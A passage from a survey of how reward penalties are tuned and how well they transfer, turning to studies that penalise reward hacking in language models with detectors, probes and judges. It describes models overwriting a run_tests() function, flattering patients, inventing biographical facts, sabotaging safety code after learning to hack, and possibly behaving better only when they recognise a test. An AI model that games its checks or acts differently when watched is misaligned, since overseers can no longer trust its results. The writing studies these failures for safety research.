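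The researchers developed the unsupervised method by trying 24 configurations on four of the tasks and comparing their benchmark scores. The scores therefore influenced the method's design, even though the method doesn't use them when it runs. The researchers disclose this and report that the ranking stays the same when they exclude those four tasks, or all seven tasks they used during development. Designers of safety penalties could run the same check.

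Judging by eye was much less reliable on some tasks than on others. Two of the researchers rated recordings for whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score for a robot arm doing jobs such as pressing a button, but only at 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. One robot that scratched a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the available reward, even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video. A judge with force readings could have caught the problem, but only if the designer had first realised that force mattered.

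### How researchers tune in practice

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small gridworld, where the agent must drink before it can eat and should spend as little time hungry as possible. The experts chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the reward.

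Of these experts, 68% overfitted the reward to their own algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy did not do the task as intended. Booth and colleagues attribute this partly to the experts judging how good each situation was by itself, whereas the agent maximises the total reward over time. For instance, if an agent earns as much per step when it is hungry but not thirsty as when it has eaten, it has no incentive to stop drinking and look for food.

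In a separate experiment with over 5,000 rewards for a similar task, Booth and colleagues changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm and ranked the rewards again. The new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones. A reward can therefore fail to transfer even when the environment stays the same. If a λ tuned with PPO fails in a new house under a different algorithm, the cause may be the change of algorithm rather than the change of house.

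In the audit of driving rewards by Knox and colleagues, all eight research groups that described their process had used trial and error. Of the ten publications the audit examined most closely, only one fully specified the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues got the missing details for the other nine by writing to the researchers. They also suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to tune the reward, so the reward may be fitted to a shorter training run than the final one.

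They consider trial and error legitimate when it teaches designers something about the goal. If a robot breaks a mirror and the owner realises that the penalty should cover mirrors, adding them corrects the penalty. But lowering λ because the robot never left its charger doesn't reflect any change in the owner's view of broken objects. A record of each revision and the reason for it would let readers tell these cases apart.

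Tuning effort also varies greatly between the methods that papers compare. Eimer and colleagues found that the developers of one algorithm had used 810 training runs to tune it, while the publication for another baseline did not describe its tuning. One of the search tools that Eimer and colleagues tested needed only 64 runs to find settings that ranked slightly ahead of the first algorithm's published ones. The number of runs is an imperfect measure of effort, so a report should also name the search method.

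Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of tuning effort so far, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 policies on 114 sets of recorded behaviour, using nearly a million hours of GPU time. In 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, results varied more between settings than between seeds. Researchers who try two values of λ with ten seeds each may therefore do better to try more values with fewer seeds.

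Most of the improvement on robot and navigation tasks came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried, although the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. The ranking also depended on the choice of tasks. When Omi and colleagues drew ten datasets at random from the 57 for these tasks, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first in about a quarter of the draws. With 25 datasets, this fell to about 10%. Most of the safety studies described so far used three to nine environments, so their rankings of penalties may be at least as unstable.

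### A protocol for penalties that change during training

Some penalties change as the agent learns. AUP's λ rises on a schedule in SafeLife, for example, and Lagrangian methods adjust theirs according to recent damage. Such methods can look better than a fixed λ simply because their designers spent more effort on tuning them. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes an evaluation protocol for rewards that change during training. It requires three comparisons:

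- **No added reward.** This shows whether the addition has any effect.
- **The best fixed version.** This shows whether a changing reward is needed. For a Lagrangian method, it means a sweep over fixed values of λ, as in the study by Spoor and colleagues.
- **The same method with its adjustment frozen.** This separates the benefit of the adjustment from the benefit of the penalty itself. A designer could, for instance, train a new agent with λ held at the value where the rule had settled.

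All versions should have comparable tuning budgets, and designers have to decide what "comparable" means. Testing every combination of five values per setting takes five runs for a fixed penalty with one coefficient, but 125 for the Lagrangian method with three step sizes. Giving both methods 25 runs is fair to a user with limited computing time, but would cover only a fifth of the Lagrangian method's combinations. Results at several budgets would show whether the Lagrangian method's disadvantage disappears with more tuning.

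Bahrpeyma also asks for a test with a deliberately misleading signal. For the household robot, the designer could train an agent with a penalty for crossing rugs instead of breaking vases, then check how much task performance and safety suffer. This is a useful test of generalisation because a penalty moved to a new domain will probably miss some harms there and penalise some harmless changes.

The protocol also requires evaluating the agent throughout training on an independent measure, alongside the reward it receives. For a safety penalty, that measure is the hidden score. Suppose the penalty and the real damage both fall for a million steps, and then the penalty keeps falling while the damage rises. Comparing the first and last agents could still show an improvement, but the full curves would show that the agent had begun to exploit the penalty. Designers must not use the hidden curve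 to decide when to stop training, since that would be another form of selection leakage.

Bahrpeyma presents these criteria as a standard for future work and did not check existing studies against them. A study could meet every criterion while tuning λ separately in each environment, so a study that claims transfer also needs to state which environments its designers had seen when they chose λ.

### What to report

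Eimer and colleagues' tuning checklist covers the settings searched, the budget, the score used for selection, and separate seeds for tuning and testing. Safety studies need to report failures in more detail. Some researchers leave out unstable runs, as Leike and colleagues did with the worst quarter of theirs, but those may be the runs that matter most for safety. Studies of methods meant for real homes or roads also need to report damage done during tuning.

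The table below shows such a report for an imaginary study that tunes the household robot's λ in two houses and tests it in four others. The last column follows Bahrpeyma's practice of stating what readers can't conclude if an item is missing.

| Item | Example entry | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Values tried | λ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10; one earlier penalty formula, dropped because it ignored mirrors | Whether the result is the best of five attempts or of 500 |
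| Runs per value | 5 seeds in each tuning house; 20 new seeds in each test house | Whether the chosen λ was lucky |
| Selection score | The largest λ that kept 90% of the task reward earned without a penalty; hidden safety score not used | Whether a designer without the hidden score could have made the same choice |
| Environments seen during tuning | Houses 1 and 2; the team first ran agents in houses 3 to 6 after fixing λ | Whether the test is about tuned-reward transfer or method transfer |
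| Algorithm and training length | PPO, 5 million steps in both tuning and testing | Whether a failure comes from the house or from a change in training |
| Failures | 3 of 50 tuning runs crashed and count as failures; at λ = 10 the robot stayed on its charger; 412 vases broken during tuning | Whether the averages leave out the worst agents, and how much harm the search would do in a real house |
| Compute | 50 tuning runs and 80 test runs at 2 GPU-hours each, 260 GPU-hours in total; the same again for the agent without a penalty | Whether the penalty won because it received more tuning |
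| Results | Task reward and broken vases for each house; after the main test, the full sweep of λ in houses 3 to 6, with the sensitivity | How close λ was to failing, and whether one house hides behind the average |

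## Evidence from language models

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where a program or a second model scores each answer. *Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The agent that stepped back and forth over one arrow in the boat race was reward hacking. Similarly, a language model that can change the tests for its code can pass them without solving the problem.

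Çağatan and Zhao trained their gridworld models without a safety penalty, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 penalised reward hacking during training. These studies' results are relevant to all three kinds of transfer.

### From a detector's verdict to a penalty

Most of these studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, often 16, and the training program scores them all. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

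To penalise hacking, designers need a detector that identifies hacks. It can be an ordinary program, such as one that checks whether the model edited a test file. It can also be a *judge*, which is a second language model that reads the response, or a *probe*, which is a small classifier that takes the trained model's internal activations as input. The reward becomes R − λD, where D is 1 if the detector flags the response and 0 if it doesn't. The rate of detected hacks can fall without the true rate falling, because training also favours hacks that the detector misses. Researchers therefore need a measure of hacking that is independent of the detector.

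*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives an example from a coding task where a response earns 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for code that compiles, so a successful hack earns 3.5 before any penalty. With a penalty of λ = 3 for flagged responses and a detector that is right 90% of the time, the hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. A model that works honestly and solves 35% of the problems earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 on average. The last term is the average penalty from the detector wrongly flagging 10% of honest answers.

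The same arithmetic shows how the penalty can fail on harder problems, which was also an issue in the three rooms. If the model solves a share p of the problems, honest work earns more reward only when λ is above 3.75 × (1 − p). This threshold is 2.4 for a model that solves 35% and 3.6 for one that solves 5%. A λ of 3 is therefore enough in the first case but not in the second, although the loophole and the detector are the same.

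A very heavy penalty can also lead a model to stop doing its task. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and scaled it with the probe's score, 40% of training runs ended with a model that wrote useless answers, such as a function that returns its input unchanged. These answers received almost no penalty, just as the household robot avoided its penalty by staying on the charger.

### What counts as a new domain

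For a language model, "a new domain" can mean very different things:

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The problems | The model trains on some programming puzzles and faces others, and can overwrite the tests in both | The loophole and the kind of work |
| The loophole | In training the model can edit the tests; in the new setting it can only copy the expected answers into its program | The kind of work |
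| The kind of work | The model moves from programming to medical advice | Little beyond the use of text |

Testing on new problems with an old loophole is like testing on held-out levels from one generator. A new loophole is a harder test, because a detector that recognises edited tests may not recognise copied answers. All three cases use text, so researchers can test policy transfer in each.

### The Qwen3-4B benchmark

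*Steering RL Training*, which Wong, Engels and Nanda published in December 2025, compares several interventions on one loophole. The task is for Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, to solve medium and hard puzzles from the programming site LeetCode. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. It doesn't mention the loophole, which is that if the model defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one.

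Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. Without an intervention, it found the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps in every run. The trained models hacked on 79% of the test problems, and on another 14% they overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. The test prompts used other names for the function, such as verify_answer, so the models had not simply memorised one name.

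The researchers used each detector in two ways. One was to penalise flagged responses by an amount equal to the reward for a correct answer. The other was *screening*, which drops flagged responses from the update. Screening doesn't change the reward, but it is a natural alternative to a penalty. Each condition had three training runs.

| Detector | Hacking with a penalty | Hacking with screening | Task performance |
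|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | About 0% | 0.9% | Better than after training without the loophole |
| Probe | 0% | One run of three learned to hack | Better than with the judge |
| Judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | No run above 20% | Two runs of three learned to hack | Clearly worse than with the other two |

The judge was right only about half the time during training. Penalising the answers it flagged still gave some protection because it caught 85–95% of the hacks, but it also flagged many honest answers, and the model learned less about programming. In general, penalties prevented hacking better than screening did, but with equally accurate detectors they reduced task performance by about 2.3 percentage points more.

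A third intervention, *inoculation prompting*, instructs the model to exploit loopholes during training and removes that instruction afterwards. This is meant to make the model associate hacking with the instruction. By the end of some runs the model hacked little, but in others it hacked almost all the time. The prompt that best prevented hacking also harmed task performance most.

Each condition had only three runs, and in most runs the hack either stayed rare or spread to 40–60% of responses. One run that learned to hack could therefore raise a condition's average by 13 to 20 points. With an artificial detector that gave the true label 90% of the time, for example, the average hacking rate was 15% because one of the three runs had learned to hack.

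The benchmark combines new problems with an old loophole. The researchers also trained the model on a few variants of the loophole, once each and without any intervention. In one, the prompt explained that run_tests() raises an error when a test fails, and the hacking rate was about 21% instead of 79%. A single run can't establish how much of that difference comes from the wording, but it suggests that the rate without a penalty can vary a lot between similar loopholes.

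### From coding to medical chat and biographies

Wong and colleagues (2026) used ten training runs per condition and added two other kinds of work. They also revisited the coding task, where some of the earlier results changed.

The 2025 probe was trained on examples of this particular hack, and using it as a penalty kept hacking at 0%. The main 2026 probe was trained on general examples of deception, which is closer to what a designer would have for an unknown loophole. When that probe or a judge supplied the penalty, the model learned to hack in most runs. The 2025 probe had also outperformed an artificial detector that was 90% accurate, whereas in 2026 that detector did at least as well as the new probe.

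Screening with perfect labels worked almost perfectly in three runs but later failed in four of ten. If each run has a 40% chance of failing, three runs will all succeed 22% of the time, so the earlier result may have been luck. The later runs were also twice as long. The labels covered only responses that overwrote the tests and failed to solve the problem. Responses that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem escaped screening, so the model could still learn to overwrite tests.

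The new environments have different flaws. In medical chat, the model answers patients' questions, each ending with a hint at a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's mistake, so it can gain reward by flattering the patient. In the other task, it writes one-paragraph biographies and receives scores for accuracy, detail and quality. The detail score counts double and rises with the number of factual claims, whether or not they are true, so the model can raise its reward by inventing facts.

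Wong and colleagues carried some choices over from coding and made others again:

| Kept across the three environments | Set again in each environment |
|---|---|
| The learning algorithm's main settings, tuned on coding | The number of training steps |
| The probe's design | The examples that train the probe: deception, flattery or invented facts |
| The judge's general instructions | A paragraph telling the judge how the scoring works |
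| The rule that the penalty equals the reward for a correct answer | The penalty itself: 3 in coding, 1 in medical chat, and the sum of the three scores for biographies |
| The way a threshold turns a detector's score into a verdict | The threshold |

The original threshold could not be reused in the new environments. At a setting that wrongly flagged about 10% of honest answers, the coding probe caught 51% of hacks and the medical probe only 18%. The final medical threshold caught 75% of hacks, but it also flagged 48% of honest answers. Wong and colleagues chose the final thresholds in both new environments using labelled responses, many of them from models that had already learned to hack there. This is a form of selection leakage, since a designer who wants to prevent an unknown hack won't have those labels. Wong and colleagues suggest that the rate of flagged responses in the first 15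 to 20 training steps could have replaced these labels.

They first tried a simple version of each detector as a penalty. Then, using what they had learned from coding, they lowered the thresholds, chose easier training problems and used a stronger judge. They also switched the probe from a penalty to screening. The table gives the change in the hacking rate, in percentage points, compared with no intervention.

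| | Medical chat | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, simple | No reduction | No reduction |
| Probe, revised | −22.4 | −9 |
| Judge, simple | Some reduction | No reduction |
| Judge, revised | −23.2 | −86.2 |

The probe and the judge were almost equally good in medical chat, but only the judge worked well for biographies. The probe caught about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training on biographies, compared with 68% in its earlier test. Easier problems and screening, both lessons from coding, helped in medical chat but made the probe slightly worse on biographies. A designer who compared the options only on medical chat could easily have picked the wrong one for biographies.

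The biographies also show that a combined score can hide reward hacking. On the study's official performance measure, which weights accuracy, detail and quality equally, the model trained without a penalty scored 1.46, while the one trained with the revised judge scored 1.25. The first model had more than tripled its detail score by inventing facts, and its accuracy had fallen from 0.23 to 0.11. The second model's accuracy had risen to 0.32.

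This is good evidence that the method transfers, at least with a judge, but not that a tuned penalty does, because the threshold, the size of the penalty and part of the detector changed each time. An earlier abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, for the ICML conference, reported that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. The more cautious November version says only that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, and that none removed it completely without affecting performance. All the results come from one small model.

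### One coefficient for four models

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, kept the coefficient fixed and changed the model. Their loophole also lets the model rewrite the tests for LeetCode problems. The detector is a score for "shortcut" thinking, which they build without any examples of hacked code:

1. Write 80 pairs of similar sentences about tasks other than coding. In each pair, one sentence describes gaming a measure and the other describes pursuing its purpose.
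2. Run 60 of the pairs through the model and average the difference in its activations. The result is a direction in the space of activations. The other 20 pairs check that it separates the two kinds of sentence.
3. For each response in training, measure how far the model's activations lie along that direction. Express this as z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average.
4. If z is above 0, multiply the reward by 1 − α × σ(z), where σ is a curve that rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. If z is 0 or less, leave the reward alone.

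When the coefficient α is 1, a hack worth 3.5 points with z = 1 is reduced to 0.94 points, still more than the 0.5 for honest code that compiles but fails. When α is 2, the same hack is reduced to −1.6 points. This probably explains why the hacking rate of Phi-4-mini, the first model tested, was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2.

Wu and Tang chose α = 2 based on these Phi-4-mini results and reused it for Llama-3.2-3B. They then ran two Qwen3 models under the same protocol. Each cell shows the result without the penalty, then with it.

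| Model | Hacking rate | LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% → 24.9% | 1.2% → 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% → 15.1% | 1.9% → 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% → 18.1% | 11.5% → 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% → 16.0% | 14.0% → 24.5% |

The fall is similar in all four models, and every model hacked heavily without the penalty. The formula may help α carry over between models, because at α = 2 any response with an above-average shortcut score gets zero or negative reward, whatever the model or the units of reward. The penalty made little difference to honest work when Phi-4-mini trained without access to the tests, even though some correct answers will always have above-average scores and so lose their reward. The model solved 15.0% of the problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it.

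An ordinary judge given a general question about hacking also reduced the rate, to 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and 23.6% for Llama. The shortcut score improved on these results by only 7 to 9 points.

This is transfer of a tuned reward between models, which matters to developers who replace their models every few months. It provides little evidence about transfer between domains, because Wu and Tang measured hacking only on LeetCode problems with the original loophole. They also tested the models on two other programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, but the models could not access the tests there, so those results measure programming ability, not safety.

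### Penalties that a model writes during training

No program can check whether an answer is right in creative writing or counselling, so developers often use a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained language models against two such reward models and found that both were easy to exploit. After training on the creative-writing reward model alone, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In clinical counselling, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

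The Dynalize method adds penalties as these habits appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 responses with their scores, looks for a habit that the reward model seems to reward, and writes a rule against it. A smaller judge then checks every response against all the current rules, and each broken rule carries a penalty of λ = 0.5. The method drops rules that no response breaks any longer.

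Both tasks used the same λ. This choice has some justification because both reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, so a given difference in scores has the same meaning in each task. If one response scores 0.5 more than another, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 62% of the time. Each broken rule therefore cancels a lead of 0.5 in either task. The justification weakens once training produces responses very different from those people rated, since the predictions may then be badly wrong.

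Baldo and colleagues measured counselling quality with MindEval and creative writing quality with EQ-Bench, both outside benchmarks. The table gives the best score during training and the average near the end.

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Writing, best | Writing, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

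Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. With penalties, the benchmark score fell much less and peaked higher. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the main counselling results, so it may have scored replies higher simply because they followed its own rules. Baldo and colleagues repeated the scoring with a different judge, Kimi-K3, which also scored Dynalize higher, by 4.05 to 3.59 near the end of training.

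Only λ and the procedure stayed the same between the two tasks, since the rules were new each time. Another experiment suggests that a fixed list of rules would soon be out of date. Baldo and colleagues used the habits they had found to make about 15,000 new training pairs, and retrained the counselling reward model with them. The language model then learned to exploit the retrained reward model too, mostly through different habits. The procedure also found these, but the old list would have missed most of them.

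Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, reused a detector in a new domain. They train one model to exploit a reward model, and they train a second network, the *auditor*, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's activations. In later training, the auditor multiplies the reward by a number between 0 and 1, which is low for suspicious responses. In the domain where the auditor was trained, this reduced the rate of flattering answers from Llama-3.1-8B from 67.6% to 36.4%, close to the 34.1% before reinforcement learning. In programming, the rate of gamed tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4%.

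Beigi and colleagues report that an auditor trained in one of their three domains also helped suppress exploits in the other two. This is closer to transferring a finished penalty between domains than the medical and biography experiments were, because each probe in those experiments had its own training examples. Their results also suggest why transfer might work. A model trained to game programming tests became 22.5% more prone to flattery, although it was not rewarded for flattery, so the two faults may have something in common. A multiplier shares a weakness with Carmel and Katz's α, which is that its effect depends on the sign of the reward. Multiplying a score of −2 by 0.1 raises it to −0.2, which favours the suspicious response.

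### When the unpenalised model doesn't misbehave

Suppose a developer penalises hacking in one coding task, tests the model on a new one and finds hacks in 4% of its answers. This is evidence of transfer only if a model trained without the penalty hacks more often on the new task. If that model also hacks in 4% of its answers, the penalty has had no effect there.

*Investigating reward hacking* tested whether models trained to exploit some kinds of loophole would also exploit others. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. It fine-tuned several models on examples of hacks for 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new loopholes. When the prompt didn't ask, GPT-OSS 20B still hacked in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so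 in fewer than 5%.

A penalty tested on Qwen 3 in this way would therefore have little hacking to prevent, and even if it worked, its effect would be hard to confirm. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 1,100 responses from each model to detect a fall from 4% to 2%, but only about 150 to detect a fall from 25% to 12.5%. EleutherAI continued with GPT-OSS for a similar reason, since it first wanted to produce hacking reliably.

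Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite tests in every unprotected run of the 2025 benchmark. EleutherAI's finding is about whether the habit spreads to new loopholes, and other training can make it spread. The finding therefore doesn't mean that Qwen models are safe to leave unpenalised.

Problem difficulty also affects the baseline. Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini settled into solving easier LeetCode problems honestly with no penalty, so even a useless penalty would have looked perfect in that test. Wong and colleagues found that 60% of unprotected runs learned to hack on their easy set, compared with 100% on the hard one.

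Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Countdown-Code* by also measuring the unpenalised model on the new tasks. Their training task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can cheat by editing either. They first trained the model on a stronger model's solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. During the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat in up to 96% of its answers.

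A penalty for cheating in the game reduced the rate of cheating to below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues then tested the model on ordinary programming problems, without further training. The model could see a few of the tests for each problem, so it could cheat in a different way, by writing their answers straight into its program. The figures for these problems are the share of hacks among programs that passed the visible tests.

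| Training on the arithmetic game | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38% | 14% |
| Heaviest penalty | 15% | 3% |

The 3% hacking rate on LeetCode is informative because the unpenalised model reached 14%. On HumanEval, the penalty cut the hacking rate by more than half, to 15%, but that is about five times the original model's 3%. A judge model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial, so the exact figures are uncertain.

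This is policy transfer to a new loophole, from a game to more realistic programming. It doesn't show that the same penalty would work if a new model were trained on HumanEval. A program that checks for edited files would find nothing there, because a model can copy an answer into its solution without editing any tests.

The size of the penalty may also suit only some problems. In the game, an honest success earns a reward of 1, an honest failure earns 0, and a hack under the heaviest penalty earns 0.25. Honest work therefore earns a higher average reward than hacking only if the model solves more than a quarter of the problems. Khalifa and colleagues' model could solve that many, but hacking might return with a weaker model or a harder game.

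### Reports from developers

Companies that build large models can run the most relevant tests, because they can penalise a fault in one part of training and look for effects elsewhere. *Steering RL Training* mentions one such result from Anthropic, in which a penalty based on true labels for reward hacking also limited the spread from hacking to broader misbehaviour in a large model.

The baseline for that comparison is the behaviour of Claude models that had learned to hack coding tests. Khalifa and colleagues recount that these models went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings. The penalty therefore had misbehaviour to prevent outside its own domain, which makes this stronger evidence for policy transfer than a low rate alone. But developers lack true labels for an unknown loophole, and the error-prone detectors in the Qwen3-4B experiments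 did much worse than perfect ones.

When the training data are private, outsiders can't check whether a developer's test was held out. For the counselling half of Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues, several of whom work at the health company Sword Health, used 10,000 private conversation samples and a proprietary reward model. Three of them had also helped to create MindEval, the benchmark they used to measure the result. They had good reasons to keep patients' conversations private, but readers can't tell how closely those conversations resemble the benchmark. The creative-writing half used public prompts and a published reward model, so others can examine it.

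Overlap between the test and the training data can hide a failure to generalise. Suppose misbehaviour on a company's safety test falls from 10% to 1% after training. If nine tenths of the test's scenarios resemble the training data, the penalty could have eliminated misbehaviour in those and had no effect on the rest.

A model that recognises tests could produce the same numbers. For example, a model might misbehave in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If training teaches it to recognise nine out of ten tests, the measured rate falls from 10% to 1%, but its behaviour with real users doesn't change. Testing on more scenarios of the same kind would not show whether the model behaves better or has only learned to recognise tests.

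Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. Wu and Tang built an "evaluation awareness" score in the same way as their shortcut score, from sentences in which a speaker does or doesn't suspect a test. As the models learned to hack, the score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly changed in Llama-3.2-3B, so it is not yet dependable. A developer could still report separate misbehaviour rates for scenarios where such a score is high and where it is low, and compare both with the rate in ordinary use.
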